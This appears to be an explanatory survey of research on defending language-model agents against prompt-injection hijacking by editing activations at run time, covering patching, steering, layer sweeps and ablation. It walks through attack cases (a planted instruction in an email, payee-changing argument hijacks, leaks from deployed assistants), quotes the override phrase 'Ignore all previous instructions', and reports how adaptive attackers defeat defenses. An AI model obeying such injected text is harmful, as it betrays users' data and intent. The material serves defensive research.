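# Repairing a language model's internals at run time as a defense against hijacking

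## Hijacking, activations and the missing clean run

Hijacking a language model means making it pursue an attacker's instruction instead of its user's or developer's. Most defenses work on text, filtering what the model reads or checking what it is about to do. Another approach tries to change the numbers the model computes while handling a request, so that the attacker's instruction no longer determines what the model does. In the laboratory, researchers do this by copying numbers from a second run of the same request without the attack. A deployed system has no such second run, which causes much of the approach's difficulty.

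### An order inside an email

A user asks an assistant to summarize some emails. The assistant is an agent, a language model that can call tools, in this case one that reads the inbox and one that sends mail. One otherwise ordinary email contains an instruction, added by a stranger, to send an email of the stranger's choosing. An undefended model may well send it. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) works through a real sample of this attack from LLMail-Inject, a public red-teaming challenge.

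The attack is a prompt injection, which *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines as a model following instructions embedded in the content it reads "as if the user had given them". The injection is indirect when the instruction is in material the model retrieves, such as an email, a web page or a tool result, so the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) lists three cases from deployed products. A crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send internal data to an attacker without a click from the user. An agent read a planted message in a public GitHub issue and then published its user's private repository data. Slack AI leaked the contents of private channels after someone posted an instruction in a public one.

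Some attacks, called argument hijacks, change a value in a legitimate tool call rather than triggering a new action. If the user has asked the model to pay a bill, for example, the attacker only needs to change the payee.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse, and the person typing is usually the attacker. A jailbroken model produces something harmful in itself, such as weapons instructions. But an injected instruction can be a legitimate task, as *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Sending an email is fine when the user wants it sent, so whether it is wrong depends on who gave the instruction, which a list of forbidden content can't show.

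### What the model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer combines a token's vector with information from earlier tokens and adds the result back to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, which papers often write as $h_{\ell,t}$ for layer $\ell$ and token position $t$.

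In the first stage, prefill, the model reads its input and computes activations for every token. In the second, generation, it writes its answer one token at a time, using stored results from the tokens before it. The stranger's sentence in the email might occupy thirty positions. Whatever the model computes there during prefill remains available for every word it writes afterwards, including the name of the tool it calls. Editing those thirty positions during prefill can therefore change the action without any edit during generation. An agent repeats both stages, since every tool result is new input to read.

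### Copying from a clean run

Activation patching is the standard way to find out which activations matter. Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), describe it as three forward passes, a forward pass being one trip of the input through the layers. For the email the procedure runs like this:

1. Run the model on the email without the stranger's instruction, and save the activations. This is the clean run.
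2. Run it on the email with the instruction, and record that it moves toward the send tool.
3. Run the attacked input again, but at one chosen layer and token overwrite the activation with the saved one. Then let the remaining layers compute as usual.

If the model goes back to summarizing, the overwritten activation carried something that the hijack depended on. The run that supplies the replacement is the donor. A patch seldom works completely, so researchers score the share of clean behavior it brings back. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which applies patching to letter-counting tasks, divides the gain from the patch by the whole gap between the clean and the attacked run:

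$$R = \frac{s_p - s_a}{s_c - s_a}$$

where $s_c$, $s_a$ and $s_p$ are the model's scores in the clean, attacked and patched runs. Let the score be the model's preference for summarizing over sending, and suppose that it is 6 in the clean run, −2 in the attacked run and 4 after the patch. The patch has then restored (4 + 2) / (6 + 2), or 75 percent.

Researchers can also copy activations from the attacked run into the clean one. According to Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), this shows what breaks the behavior, while copying from the clean run into the attacked one shows what restores it. A repair therefore has to copy from the clean run into the attacked one.

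The method is slow and somewhat fiddly. A full search needs a forward pass for every component, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Trying every position of a 300-token email in every layer of a 30-layer model would take 9,000 passes. The two runs also have to line up. If one email has an extra sentence, every later token shifts, so position 200 may not match between the runs. Researchers avoid this by using prompts of the same length or by patching only the last token before the model acts. They also have to confine the patch to prefill. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) leaves generation untouched because the saved activations would otherwise overwrite those of every new token.

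Patching can undo hijacks. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) paired Slack runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work in banking, Slack, travel booking and an office workspace. The runs in each pair shared a task, but one was hijacked and the other resisted, and the researchers swapped the residual stream between them. When they copied in the resisted run's activation at layer 20, only 15.2 percent of the hijacked runs still reached the attacker's goal. The opposite swap made 65.4 percent of the resisted runs reach it, compared with 5.6 to 7.5 percent for control edits such as a random direction. Changing the activation at one place in the network can therefore reverse the decision, but the swap copies everything the donor's activation holds, so it doesn't show which part caused the reversal.

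The donor run may not need to be clean. In *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, Tai (2026) hijacked two small models' answers to school mathematics problems by wrapping the problems in misleading text, then compared patching in the clean activation with patching in substitutes such as random noise or a vector of zeros. When the wrapper was a puzzle, the clean activation recovered the right answer in 47 percent of cases on one model and 39 percent on the other, but it did not show a large advantage over noise on either. A third combination of model and wrapper did show some advantage, though that result came from a single random seed. Some patches therefore seem to work by disrupting the hijack rather than by restoring what the attack displaced. This is mildly encouraging for defenders without a clean run, but a numeric answer is much simpler to recover than an agent's course of action, and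 Tai presents the method as a diagnostic, not a defense.

### Why a deployed system has no clean run

An experimenter who plants an attack can also run the model without it. Kale and Vishwanath ran six models through every AgentDojo pairing of user task and attacker task, with and without injections, for about 23,000 runs per model. This let them match each attacked moment to a "clean twin", in most cases the same prompt minus the injected text. The operator of a live email assistant has no clean run to compare against, because the operator sees the inbox only once, with any injected text already in it.

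Deleting the attack and running the model again requires knowing which words to delete. This is difficult because real tool results are full of harmless instructions to human readers ("please bring your laptop"), and a competent attacker avoids stock phrases. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that got past a strong filter, a paragraph describing a "post-onboarding protocol" that requires someone to collect all Slack messages and send them to an outside site. The paper also shows that the problem is circular. Testing whether an email caused a particular tool call would mean comparing the call's probability given the full email with its probability after removing the cues that prompted the call. But finding those cues already requires knowing what caused the call.

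In some cases there is no fact about which words are the attack. A user who writes "complete the to-do list in this file" has delegated authority to the file, so a run that ignores the file's instructions fails the task. Russinovich counts 36 episodes of this kind among the 180 AgentDojo episodes in his test set. Jailbreaks pose a similar problem, because some prompts contain nothing that can be removed to leave a clean one. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected 400 cases in which open models gave usable harmful help, and its examples include plain questions with no trick wording.

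A defense can always remove the whole document, but this is usually pointless because an agent asked to summarize emails, for example, can't do so without them. A softer option is to rewrite retrieved text to keep the facts but remove the commands, so that an order to send a report becomes a remark that the text calls for sending one. When He and colleagues ran an agent on rewritten text alone, the rewriting stopped every attack in that test. However, the agent completed only 61.8 percent of legitimate tasks, compared with 70.6 percent when it worked from the original text and the rewrite served only as a check. Rewriting loses details that tool calls need, and these losses add up over several steps.

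A clean run stops being a usable reference once its actions differ from those of the attacked run. Suppose the hijacked assistant sends the stranger's email at its second step, where a clean one would have written the summary. By the third step the two histories contain different actions and tool results, so there are no matching clean activations to copy into the attacked run. Even two clean runs diverge, because models sample their words and plan the same job in different orders. To keep the runs aligned, He and colleagues replay the original actions word for word and change only the retrieved text, but this also preserves whatever the agent wrote under the attacker's influence. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, warn that a model can reproduce the attacker's command from its own earlier reasoning after the injection is gone, so they blank out that reasoning too. A rerun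 also can't take back an email already sent. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists irreversible operations and changing external services among the limits of replay, since no text log can recreate them.

### What a rerun costs

Several defenses rerun the agent on altered input and use the result as a check. Zhu and colleagues hide the user's request and keep the retrieved text. If the agent makes the same tool call without the request, the call must have come from the text. Kim and colleagues drop one tool result at a time and measure how much less likely the proposed action becomes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, come closest to rebuilding a clean run. After each tool result, they ask the model in a dry run to quote any passage meant to control it. They then cut those passages and test whether the agent still proposes the pending action.

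These checks work well on standard attacks. Zhang and colleagues recorded no successful attack on AgentDojo across three models. But the checks require extra computation, since in most of these designs the agent's model has to work through each step at least twice. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, He and colleagues measured about twice the tokens and a rise in time per task from 14 to 41 seconds. Unlike edits to activations, such defenses can run on closed models through an ordinary interface.

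Sanitized reruns also make patching redundant when they succeed. If a rerun is accurate enough to supply trustworthy activations, the system can continue from that rerun, as Zhang and colleagues do. Copying activations from a clean run is therefore useful for studying hijacking but hardly useful for stopping it in a deployed system.

### Repair without a reference

Reference-free repair is an edit to activations that needs no clean run of the current request. It can still use clean runs of other requests, gathered beforehand. From many pairs of hijacked and resisted runs, researchers compute what separates the two groups on average, and then push against that difference in requests for which no pair exists. The system needs access to the model's internals and, in Russinovich's design, the boundaries of each tool result, which the serving software tracks already. It does not need to know which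 words inside those boundaries are hostile, and Russinovich found the added time and memory negligible. (Circuit breakers, which fine-tune the weights so that internal states break away from harmful continuations, seek a similar end with no edit at run time.)

The quality of such a repair depends on four things. The first is whether fewer attacks succeed. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal; agent benchmarks often call it the compromise rate. This rate depends on how the goal is defined. Russinovich reports one figure for cases where the model performed the injected action and a stricter one for cases where it delivered the attacker's exact payload, and the second can be far lower.

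A low attack success rate proves little by itself, because a model that does nothing cannot be hijacked. In Russinovich's comparison, a mechanical tool filter cut the compromise rate on the open model gpt-oss-20b to zero, but also cut legitimate task completion to 10.9 percent of its normal level. The second test therefore measures harm to legitimate use. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks the model still completes with the defense on and no attack present. Some papers report it as a percentage of all tasks and others as a percentage of what the undefended model completes, so figures from two papers may not be comparable.

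A false positive is a legitimate request that the defense flags, refuses or spoils. False positives and benign utility are related, but a defense can have many false positives without an equally large loss of utility. When Zhang and colleagues tested AttriGuard on GPT-4o, it intervened in 25.8 percent of benign tasks, while task completion fell only from 78.4 to 73.2 percent, presumably because the agent often recovered. Because attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are attacks. If one tool result in a thousand carries an attack, a false positive rate of 1 percent produces about ten false alarms for every real attack. An edit applied to every request raises no alarms, so finding its false positives requires checking which answers it made worse.

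The third test is resistance to an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and adjusts the attack to it. In tests by He and colleagues, this attacker has the defense's algorithm, the user's task, a view of the agent's inputs and outputs, and 200 attempts per case. On the 61 sampled cases with Gemini 2.5, MELON, the defense of Zhu and colleagues, let through none of the fixed attacks but 82 percent under adaptive attack. AttriGuard, tested by its own makers, went from zero to 6.6 percent. Results against fixed attacks are therefore very weak evidence that a defense will resist an adaptive attacker. If the defense edits activations, that attacker may know the exact vector in use.

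The last question is whether a repair built on one collection of attacks transfers to new wordings, to other channels such as web pages or stored memory, and to other models. The procedure for finding a vector can carry over to another model, but the vector itself cannot be expected to, because two separately trained networks do not share a coordinate system for their activations.

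## Finding a layer and position where an edit changes the decision

A reference-free repair has to be applied at a particular layer and token. At most combinations of the two, an edit doesn't change the model's choice. Researchers narrow the search with a layer sweep, which repeats activation patching at every layer while keeping the token fixed.

### The layer sweep

*Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how models carry out if-then rules, uses the standard version. The researchers patch the last token of the prompt at one layer, note whether the answer changes, and repeat this at the next layer. Over many prompts, this gives a flip rate for each layer, the share of cases in which the patch changed the answer. Once researchers find a layer with a high flip rate, they can try the edit on other tokens at that layer.

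Researchers usually patch the last token because the model computes its next word there. After the final layer, the next word depends only on the last token's activation, so copying in the donor's activation automatically produces the donor's next word. High flip rates in late layers are therefore expected and not very informative. Patches in early layers can fail to flip the decision because later layers can still read the original text from the earlier tokens. The layer where the flip rate starts to rise is more informative. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) fits a single step to the curve of flip rate by layer and takes the layer at the step as the onset.

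A large enough disturbance can change almost any answer a model gives, so a flip alone proves little. *Test, then Route* counts a flip only if the model still gives at least 30 percent of its probability to the two permitted answers, which excludes patches that reduce the output to noise. Researchers also compare the real edit's effect with that of inserting random vectors of the same size or patching an unrelated token.

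### Readable early, editable late

A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can tell instructions from ordinary text at some layers and positions. Yu and colleagues tested whether these are also the places where an edit changes the decision. If they are, the probe could replace the sweep.

Their probe had to distinguish commands meant to be followed from commands that were merely data. "Calculate 24 plus 76" appeared in both roles, after "Execute this request" and after "Summarize this note", with and without quotation marks. In the hardest test, the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training, so a probe that relied only on quotation marks would fail. The probe scored 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. These scores are AUROCs, the chance that a probe ranks a random instruction above a random piece of data, so 0.5 is guessing. A classifier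 given only surface features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508. In a less strict test on unseen prompt templates, a probe on Qwen already had a perfect score at layer 4 of 28.

To find out where edits matter, they took 100 pairs of prompts in which one called for a weather tool and the other for a calculator, and patched the last token. They then split the patch in two. Subtracting the average activation for data from the average for instructions gives a direction, a fixed vector in activation space. One patch copied only the donor's coordinate along that direction:

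$$h' = h + \big(d^\top (h^D - h)\big)\,d$$

Here $h$ is the activation in the run being repaired, $h^D$ is the donor's activation, and $d$ is the role direction scaled to length one. If the donor's coordinate along $d$ is 9 and the other run's is 2, the patch adds $7d$ to $h$ and changes nothing else. The perpendicular patch copied everything from the donor except that coordinate. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model switched tools and how much the whole-activation patch changed the gap between the two tools' logits (the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens).

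| Layer (of 28) | Logit shift, whole activation | Switched, whole activation | Switched, role coordinate only | Switched, everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0.22 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 1.21 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 34.42 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 41.05 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 47.11 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Edits at layers up to 16 switch no pair, although role is readable at much earlier layers. From layer 18, editing a single coordinate produces most of the effect. This is good evidence that readability is a poor guide to where to edit, but weaker evidence that the coordinate represents role. Both prompts in a pair are genuine user requests, so they have the same role and differ only in the tool they need, yet swapping the "role" coordinate changed the tool. The direction evidently carries something besides role in these late layers, and Yu and colleagues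 conclude only that the choice of tool is sensitive to this direction.

Having only two options also made the jump more abrupt. When the model had six tools to choose from, the whole-activation patch switched it to the donor's tool in 26 percent of cases at layer 16, 68 percent at layer 18 and 95 percent at layer 20. On Llama, which has 32 layers, the steep rise came between layers 14 and 16.

### Which token, and how far into the task

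Choosing between two tools is much simpler than working through an inbox, so Yu and colleagues also tested edits on AgentDojo. They pushed the activation back along a direction that separates hijacked from resisted runs, without using a donor, and left it alone if it was already in the normal range for benign prompts. In the 96 test runs, 84.4 percent of attacks succeeded on undefended Qwen.

Editing the last token before the agent's next action at layer 20 cut attack success to 31.3 percent. Editing the injected text cut it to 28.1 percent, and editing a random token elsewhere left it almost unchanged at 83.3 percent. The positions ranked in the same order on Llama at layer 22, where a fourth position, the final token of the tool result, fell in between at 44.8 percent. No edit turned a failed attack into a successful one, and benign utility stayed at about 95 percent on both models.

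Editing worked best at the injected text on both models, but a probe scored higher at the last token (0.972 against 0.842 on Qwen). Editing the token before each action gave nearly the full benefit, and a deployed system can always find that token, whereas it can't target the injected text.

The best layer for the edit depended on how many steps the agent had taken. On short controlled prompts, layer 24 worked best. On AgentDojo, layer 24 was still nearly as good as layer 20 for runs at their first step, with attack success of 25.0 percent compared with 22.5 percent. But in the 44 runs that had reached a third step or later, attack success was 38.6 percent with the edit at layer 20 and 84.1 percent with the edit at layer 24, which is about the rate for the whole set with no defense.

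Between those layers, the model's attention to the markup around the tool result rises from 0.312 to 0.445, which would fit the model reading the retrieved text a second time in its later layers. An edit at layer 20 might come early enough to weaken that second reading, while an edit at layer 24 would come after it. This is a guess, since Yu and colleagues did not identify the components responsible. Editing the whole tool result at layer 24 instead of one token reduced attack success to 32.3 percent, and editing one token at both layer 20 and layer 22 reduced it to 27.1 percent. They tried both remedies on the same 96 runs that had revealed the problem, so both still need testing on new runs. Whatever the explanation, a layer chosen on one-step prompts may be the wrong one for an agent.

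### An average in place of a clean run

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested patches at each layer of five models. They patched in the layer's average activations from runs in which the model resisted an attack, a donor that a deployed system could actually have.

The main setting was a customer-service assistant for a fictional company, AcmeCorp, told to discuss only the company's products. The 300 test queries included blunt attacks ("Ignore all previous instructions"), attacks wrapped in stories, and harmless questions. On the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, a probe detected attacks with at least 80 percent accuracy at every layer. Patching in the resisting average had little effect through layer 18. After that, it flipped most complying runs to resisting ones, with a peak of 91.7 percent at layer 24. The peaks on Qwen3-14B and Phi-3-mini were 85.5 and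 77.1 percent. In all five models, patching had little effect in roughly the first two fifths of the layers.

The controls are fairly convincing. Some prompts produced both obedience and resistance when the researchers sampled several answers, so the wording of these prompts could not explain the difference. At layer 24, the average of resisting runs raised the resistance rate on such prompts from 57 to 93 percent. The average of complying runs left it at 54 percent, and a random vector of matching size lowered it to 15 percent. At layers 28 to 32, however, even the complying average began to produce resistance, so changes in the decision at these layers are partly a side effect of disturbing the model.

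Layer 24 is a good place to intervene, although most of the signal that determines the decision arrives from earlier layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Replacing what either part of layer 24 contributed flipped the decision in only 21.4 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for replacing the whole activation. Layer 24 was also the best of three layers tested for detecting attacks, but an attacker who optimized text against the detector at that layer roughly halved its recall.

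The results vary widely outside the AcmeCorp queries. All the figures below are for Qwen3-4B, and a dash means Wen and colleagues give no figure.

| Attacks | Source of the average | Layer | Flipped | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcmeCorp queries | Same queries | 24 | 91.7% | – |
| Varied prompts from two public collections | Same collections | 24 | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| BIPIA attack texts, moved to the user's turn | Same texts | 24 | 69.6% | 13.0% |
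| Gandalf "ignore your instructions" prompts | Same prompts | 24 | 65.9% | 31.8% |
| Indirect injection, 600 prompts | Same prompts | 36 | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Indirect injection, 60-prompt pilot | Same prompts | 24 | 15.9% | – |
| Indirect injection, 60-prompt pilot | Direct attacks | 24 | 95.5% | – |

On the varied public prompts, the best layer stayed the same, but the effect shrank to about an eighth. Wen and colleagues attribute the drop to the variety of phrasing. The more formulaic BIPIA and Gandalf attacks flipped much more often, though those results rest on only 23 and 44 complying cases. A mismatch between donor and target doesn't explain the drop, since the AcmeCorp average did slightly better on the public prompts (18.9 percent) than the public prompts' own average.

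Averaging runs keeps what they have in common and blurs the rest. Resisting runs in the AcmeCorp set have nearly everything in common, including the correct ending, a polite refusal to discuss anything but AcmeCorp's products. The same generic refusal works for any of the attacks. The 600 indirect prompts cover 300 topics, and the differences between topics are much larger than the difference between resisting and complying. Their average therefore lies near the middle of the whole corpus, and moving a run there works exactly as well as adding a random vector of the same size.

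The 43.3 and 95.5 percent results for indirect injection can't be compared directly, because they come from different prompts, layers and donors. The model obeyed 25 percent of the injections in the large corpus and 73 percent of those in the pilot, which presented them as support tickets. The two pilot rows can be compared, because they use the same 44 complying cases and the same layer. In those rows, the donor from direct attacks, whose resisting and complying runs differ in little else, reached 95.5 percent, compared with 15.9 percent for the pilot's own average. However, the pilot's own average came from only 16 resisting runs. Wen and colleagues don't report testing the better donor on the 600 prompts, so it is unclear whether it works across varied topics.

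An average must carry more information to repair an agent than to repair a customer-service bot. To resist, the assistant in the email example has to finish summarizing these particular emails, and an average over other tasks contains no such summary. On two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, Wen and colleagues found that the resisting average did no better than a random vector at any layer of Mistral-7B. On InjecAgent at layer 16, for example, the resisting average flipped 28 percent of cases and the random vector flipped 31 percent.

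This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who more than halved attack success on AgentDojo by editing a single token. The two papers used different models, prompt formats and edits. Wen and colleagues overwrote the entire activation, including any information it held about the user's task, while Yu and colleagues moved it along one direction and kept the rest. That difference may well explain the conflicting results, though neither paper tests it. Averages from many runs may still be useful for finding the direction of an edit, even where they lose too much detail to replace an activation. In a second run of the indirect pilot, adding twice the difference between the resisting and complying averages flipped 92.5 percent of cases, close to the 95.0 percent from replacing the activation outright.

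Single-token patches are also much less effective on models that reason at length. When Wen and colleagues switched on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode, the peak flip rate fell to 21 percent. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which routes each token through a small part of its network, the peak rate was 6 percent, compared with 4 percent for a random vector. Russinovich defended a close relative of that model by editing every token of each tool result at three layers, so the weakness may come from patching only one token rather than from editing activations in general.

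### Directions that detect attacks without stopping them

Russinovich steers a model by adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs, but he only uses directions that pass a causal test. Subtracting the direction from the injected text must make attacks succeed less often, and adding it must make them succeed more often, both at a strength low enough that the model still does its job. The test includes adding because almost any damage can lower attack success, but random damage is unlikely to make a model more obedient to an attacker. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the chosen direction raised attack success from 13.5 to 55.8 percent, while matched random directions never raised it in his controls.

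Two plausible candidates failed. A "prohibition" direction separated held-out attacks cleanly, but attack success was 29.9 percent with steering and 30.3 percent without. Russinovich concludes that the direction encodes the outcome of the decision, not its cause. The other candidate was a direction that distinguishes user text from tool output. Steering along it changed attack success on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3-30B at a comparable dose, so even a direction with a convincing rationale may work on one model and not on another.

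Yu and colleagues' role direction behaved similarly on AgentDojo. At layer 20, it separated hijacked from resisted runs with an AUROC of 0.727, but editing along that direction only lowered attack success from 34.6 percent with no defense to 33.8 percent. Using a direction computed from the Slack runs lowered attack success to 21.2 percent.

The same pattern appears outside attacks. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for detecting and steering truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best steered it. Directions closer to the difference between the group averages steered better. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B handles conflicting instructions. The direction with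 the strongest linear separation steered poorly and caused refusals and repetition. Another setting in that paper appeared to have some effect, but 98.3 percent of its output was repetition loops.

A probe can detect an attack from any trace that correlates with it, including traces that don't affect what the model does next. Good detection is therefore a reason to test a direction, but it doesn't show that editing along that direction will change the model's decision.

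### Argument hijacks show up late

All these searches assume that the decision leaves a usable signal somewhere in the input. Russinovich could not find such a signal for argument hijacks, such as a changed payee. Probes on the injected text predicted whether the hijack would succeed with a score of 0.527, close to guessing, and probes on the end of the prompt and the tokens in between scored 0.447 to 0.526. The score rose to between 0.824 and 0.903 only at the point where the model was writing the hijacked value.

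The transcripts suggest why. The model first quotes the injected sentence in its own reasoning, then adopts it, and writes the attacker's value a median of about 1,300 characters into its output. By then the instruction has reached the decision through the model's own text, which an edit confined to tool results doesn't directly change. Applying an edit as the model writes didn't work either. Steering every generated token at the largest safe dose left 4 successful attacks out of 65, compared with 5 without it. An attacker who searched for effective wordings still broke 11 of 18 cases, down from 13 with the edit to tool results alone. A probe that succeeds at that late point may only be detecting a decision the model has already made.

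Yu and colleagues report a much better result. Their edit at layer 24 cut the use of malicious arguments from 88.2 to 12.4 percent, while accuracy on clean inputs fell only from 92.5 to 91.2 percent. The difference probably comes from how the attacks were worded. Their example is a direct command to send email to the attacker's address. Russinovich's defense also did well against commands that claimed authority, cutting their success by 65 to 79 percent, but it cut the success of a bare instruction by only 34 percent. A bland correction to an invoice may hardly register as an instruction. His probes were linear and covered only selected positions, so they could have missed an earlier trace.

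### When a local effect misleads

Tai's patches with random noise suggested that a patch can succeed regardless of what the donor contained. In another paper on hijacked arithmetic answers, *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking*, Tai (2026) took an activation from one clean problem and patched it into 31 other problems where a misleading puzzle had derailed the model. This recovered 55 percent of the right answers, compared with 61 percent for each problem's own clean activation, 39 percent for random noise and 16 percent for a vector of zeros. A defender could therefore store one such activation in advance. But a high recovery rate at a layer doesn't show that the layer holds the answer, since the run may merely be easy to disrupt there.

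The best layer is not very stable either. Tai split the problems randomly in half and found the best layer for each half. In the three settings with the firmest results, the halves agreed in 49, 33 and 0 percent of splits. The broader band of good layers was much more stable, and recovery inside it exceeded recovery outside it by 18 to 45 percentage points on problems not used to choose it. A defender who picks one layer from a few dozen examples is therefore likely to pick one that did best by chance.

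Later layers can also undo part of an edit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated a 7-billion-parameter model, removing one layer's contribution at a time as it completed factual statements. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. If hijacks work similarly, an edit could remove most of the attacker's signal at one layer and still change the output only a little.

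*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a simpler account, in which nothing adapts to the damage. Some components push against a signal all the time, so when the signal disappears, the push disappears with it. For a component $r$ and a signal of strength $\lambda$, the response is a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ is the same with or without an ablation, and its sign determines whether the component opposes or reinforces the signal. The researchers could test ten attention heads (the separate units within attention layers) in GPT-2 Small. Seven fit this line, and all seven opposed the signal. Such compensation would grow steadily with the dose, so a defender could measure it in advance. However, the evidence comes from one small, old model on a grammatical task, and neither paper examines hijacking.

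A steered model can also return to the original question partway through its answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models toward irrelevant subjects at every generated token. Llama-3.3-70B, asked how to calculate a probability while steered toward body positions, began writing about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to probability. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 percent of 4,877 responses. Four smaller models did so in under 1 percent. None of the 7,892 responses generated without steering contained a restart.

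Much of this self-correction seems to come from the model processing its own earlier output. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, more often than the steered model did. It is harder to explain why the steered model stays on topic afterwards. With steering still on, continuations of the model's own correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length and 8.7 with no such passage.

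After a repair, a model could treat the edit as the distraction and go back to the injected instruction, which is still in its context. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering for safety, and editing only during prefill differs from steering every generated word. Their results are still a reason to score whole runs and not just the first action after an edit. They also found that adding one sentence telling the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the recovery rate from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. An attacker who can write into a tool result could plant a similar sentence there.

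## Choosing an edit that needs no clean run

Once researchers know where to edit, they need a replacement for the activation there. Without a clean run to copy from, the simplest replacement is the average activation from runs in which the model resisted hijacking, but this can overwrite information the agent needs for its task. Most edits therefore change the activation along only one direction. They differ in how far they move it and how much they disturb harmless requests.

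To see the differences in a toy example, suppose an activation has two numbers instead of several thousand. The first, the hijack coordinate, is high when the model is about to follow a planted instruction. The second, the content coordinate, stands for everything else, such as what the emails say. The hijack direction is $d = (1, 0)$, and the hijack coordinate of an activation $h$ is $d^\top h$. The hijacked request has $h = (3, 4)$, a harmless one has $h = (0.5, 4)$, and the average hijack coordinate of harmless requests is 1.

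### Subtracting a fixed amount

The simplest edit subtracts the same vector from every activation it reaches:

$$h' = h - c\,d$$

Here $c$ is the dose. In place of a clean run, the defender needs only $d$, which comes from earlier hijacked and resisted runs. With $c = 2$, the hijacked activation becomes (1, 4). Its length also falls, from 5 to about 4.1, so some methods scale the result back to the original length:

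$$h' = \|h\|\,\frac{h - c\,d}{\|h - c\,d\|}$$

This gives about (1.21, 4.85) and is the form Russinovich uses. Restoring the length also raises the content coordinate, which needed no correction, from 4 to 4.85.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) shows that adding a vector and restoring the length is equivalent to rotating the activation on a sphere, provided that the amount added is matched to each token. This edit adds a fixed amount, so it turns different activations by different angles. In the example, it turns the hijacked activation by 23 degrees and the harmless one by 28 degrees, to about (−1.42, 3.77), so it disturbs the harmless request more than the hijacked one.

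Setting one target angle for every token doesn't solve this. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) points out that a single target forces a large rotation on activations nearly perpendicular to the direction, which are often unrelated to it. The paper proposes scaling the target by how strongly each activation already aligns with the direction.

The direction itself can also be faulty. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for "sharp" directions, in which a tiny change to the steering vector causes a large and erratic change in the model's next word. They tested three models on four behaviors, including refusing harmful requests. The sharp directions accounted for 1 to 5 percent of a typical steering vector's squared length, but steering along that part alone pushed behavior the wrong way for 53 to 100 percent of inputs,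 depending on the model, layer and behavior.

Their correction subtracts the sharp part from the vector before use:

$$v_{\text{clean}} = v - P_S\,v$$

where $P_S$ projects onto the sharp directions. Finding them takes 12 prompts and about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics processor. The cleaned vector is almost the same as the original and has almost the same effect on the first word, but it did better in open-ended writing in all 25 conditions they tested. They also found that, on three of the four behaviors, the original vector had the wrong sign at most layers. This supports Russinovich's practice of checking that a direction works both when added and when subtracted. None of the four behaviors was prompt injection, however.

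### Removing the projection

A defender can avoid choosing a dose by removing whatever hijack coordinate the activation has:

$$h' = h - (d^\top h)\,d$$

Papers often call this directional ablation. *Angular Steering* (2025) treats both ablation and adding a fixed vector as special cases of rotation within a plane. Ablation changes both the hijacked and the harmless activation to (0, 4).

Removing the projection is safe only if zero is a safe value. In the example the harmless average is 1, so the edit pushes both requests below normal. The edit also erases any legitimate use of the direction. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the role direction affected which of two legitimate tools the model chose, so deleting that coordinate could change a tool call that no attacker had tampered with. The risk is greater when the user has delegated authority to a document, because the model then has to recognize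 some retrieved text as an instruction.

### Removing only the excess

The edit that Yu and colleagues tested on AgentDojo adds one more stored number, the average coordinate $\mu$ on benign prompts, and acts only above it:

$$h' = h - \lambda\,\max(0,\; d^\top h - \mu)\,d$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the hijacked activation becomes (1, 4). The harmless activation at (0.5, 4) is below the average, so the edit does not change it.

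In practice Yu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 32, so the edit removes 32 times the excess and moves the toy activation to (−61, 4), far past the benign average. A sweep on 100 controlled prompts at layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B shows why they chose such a large value.

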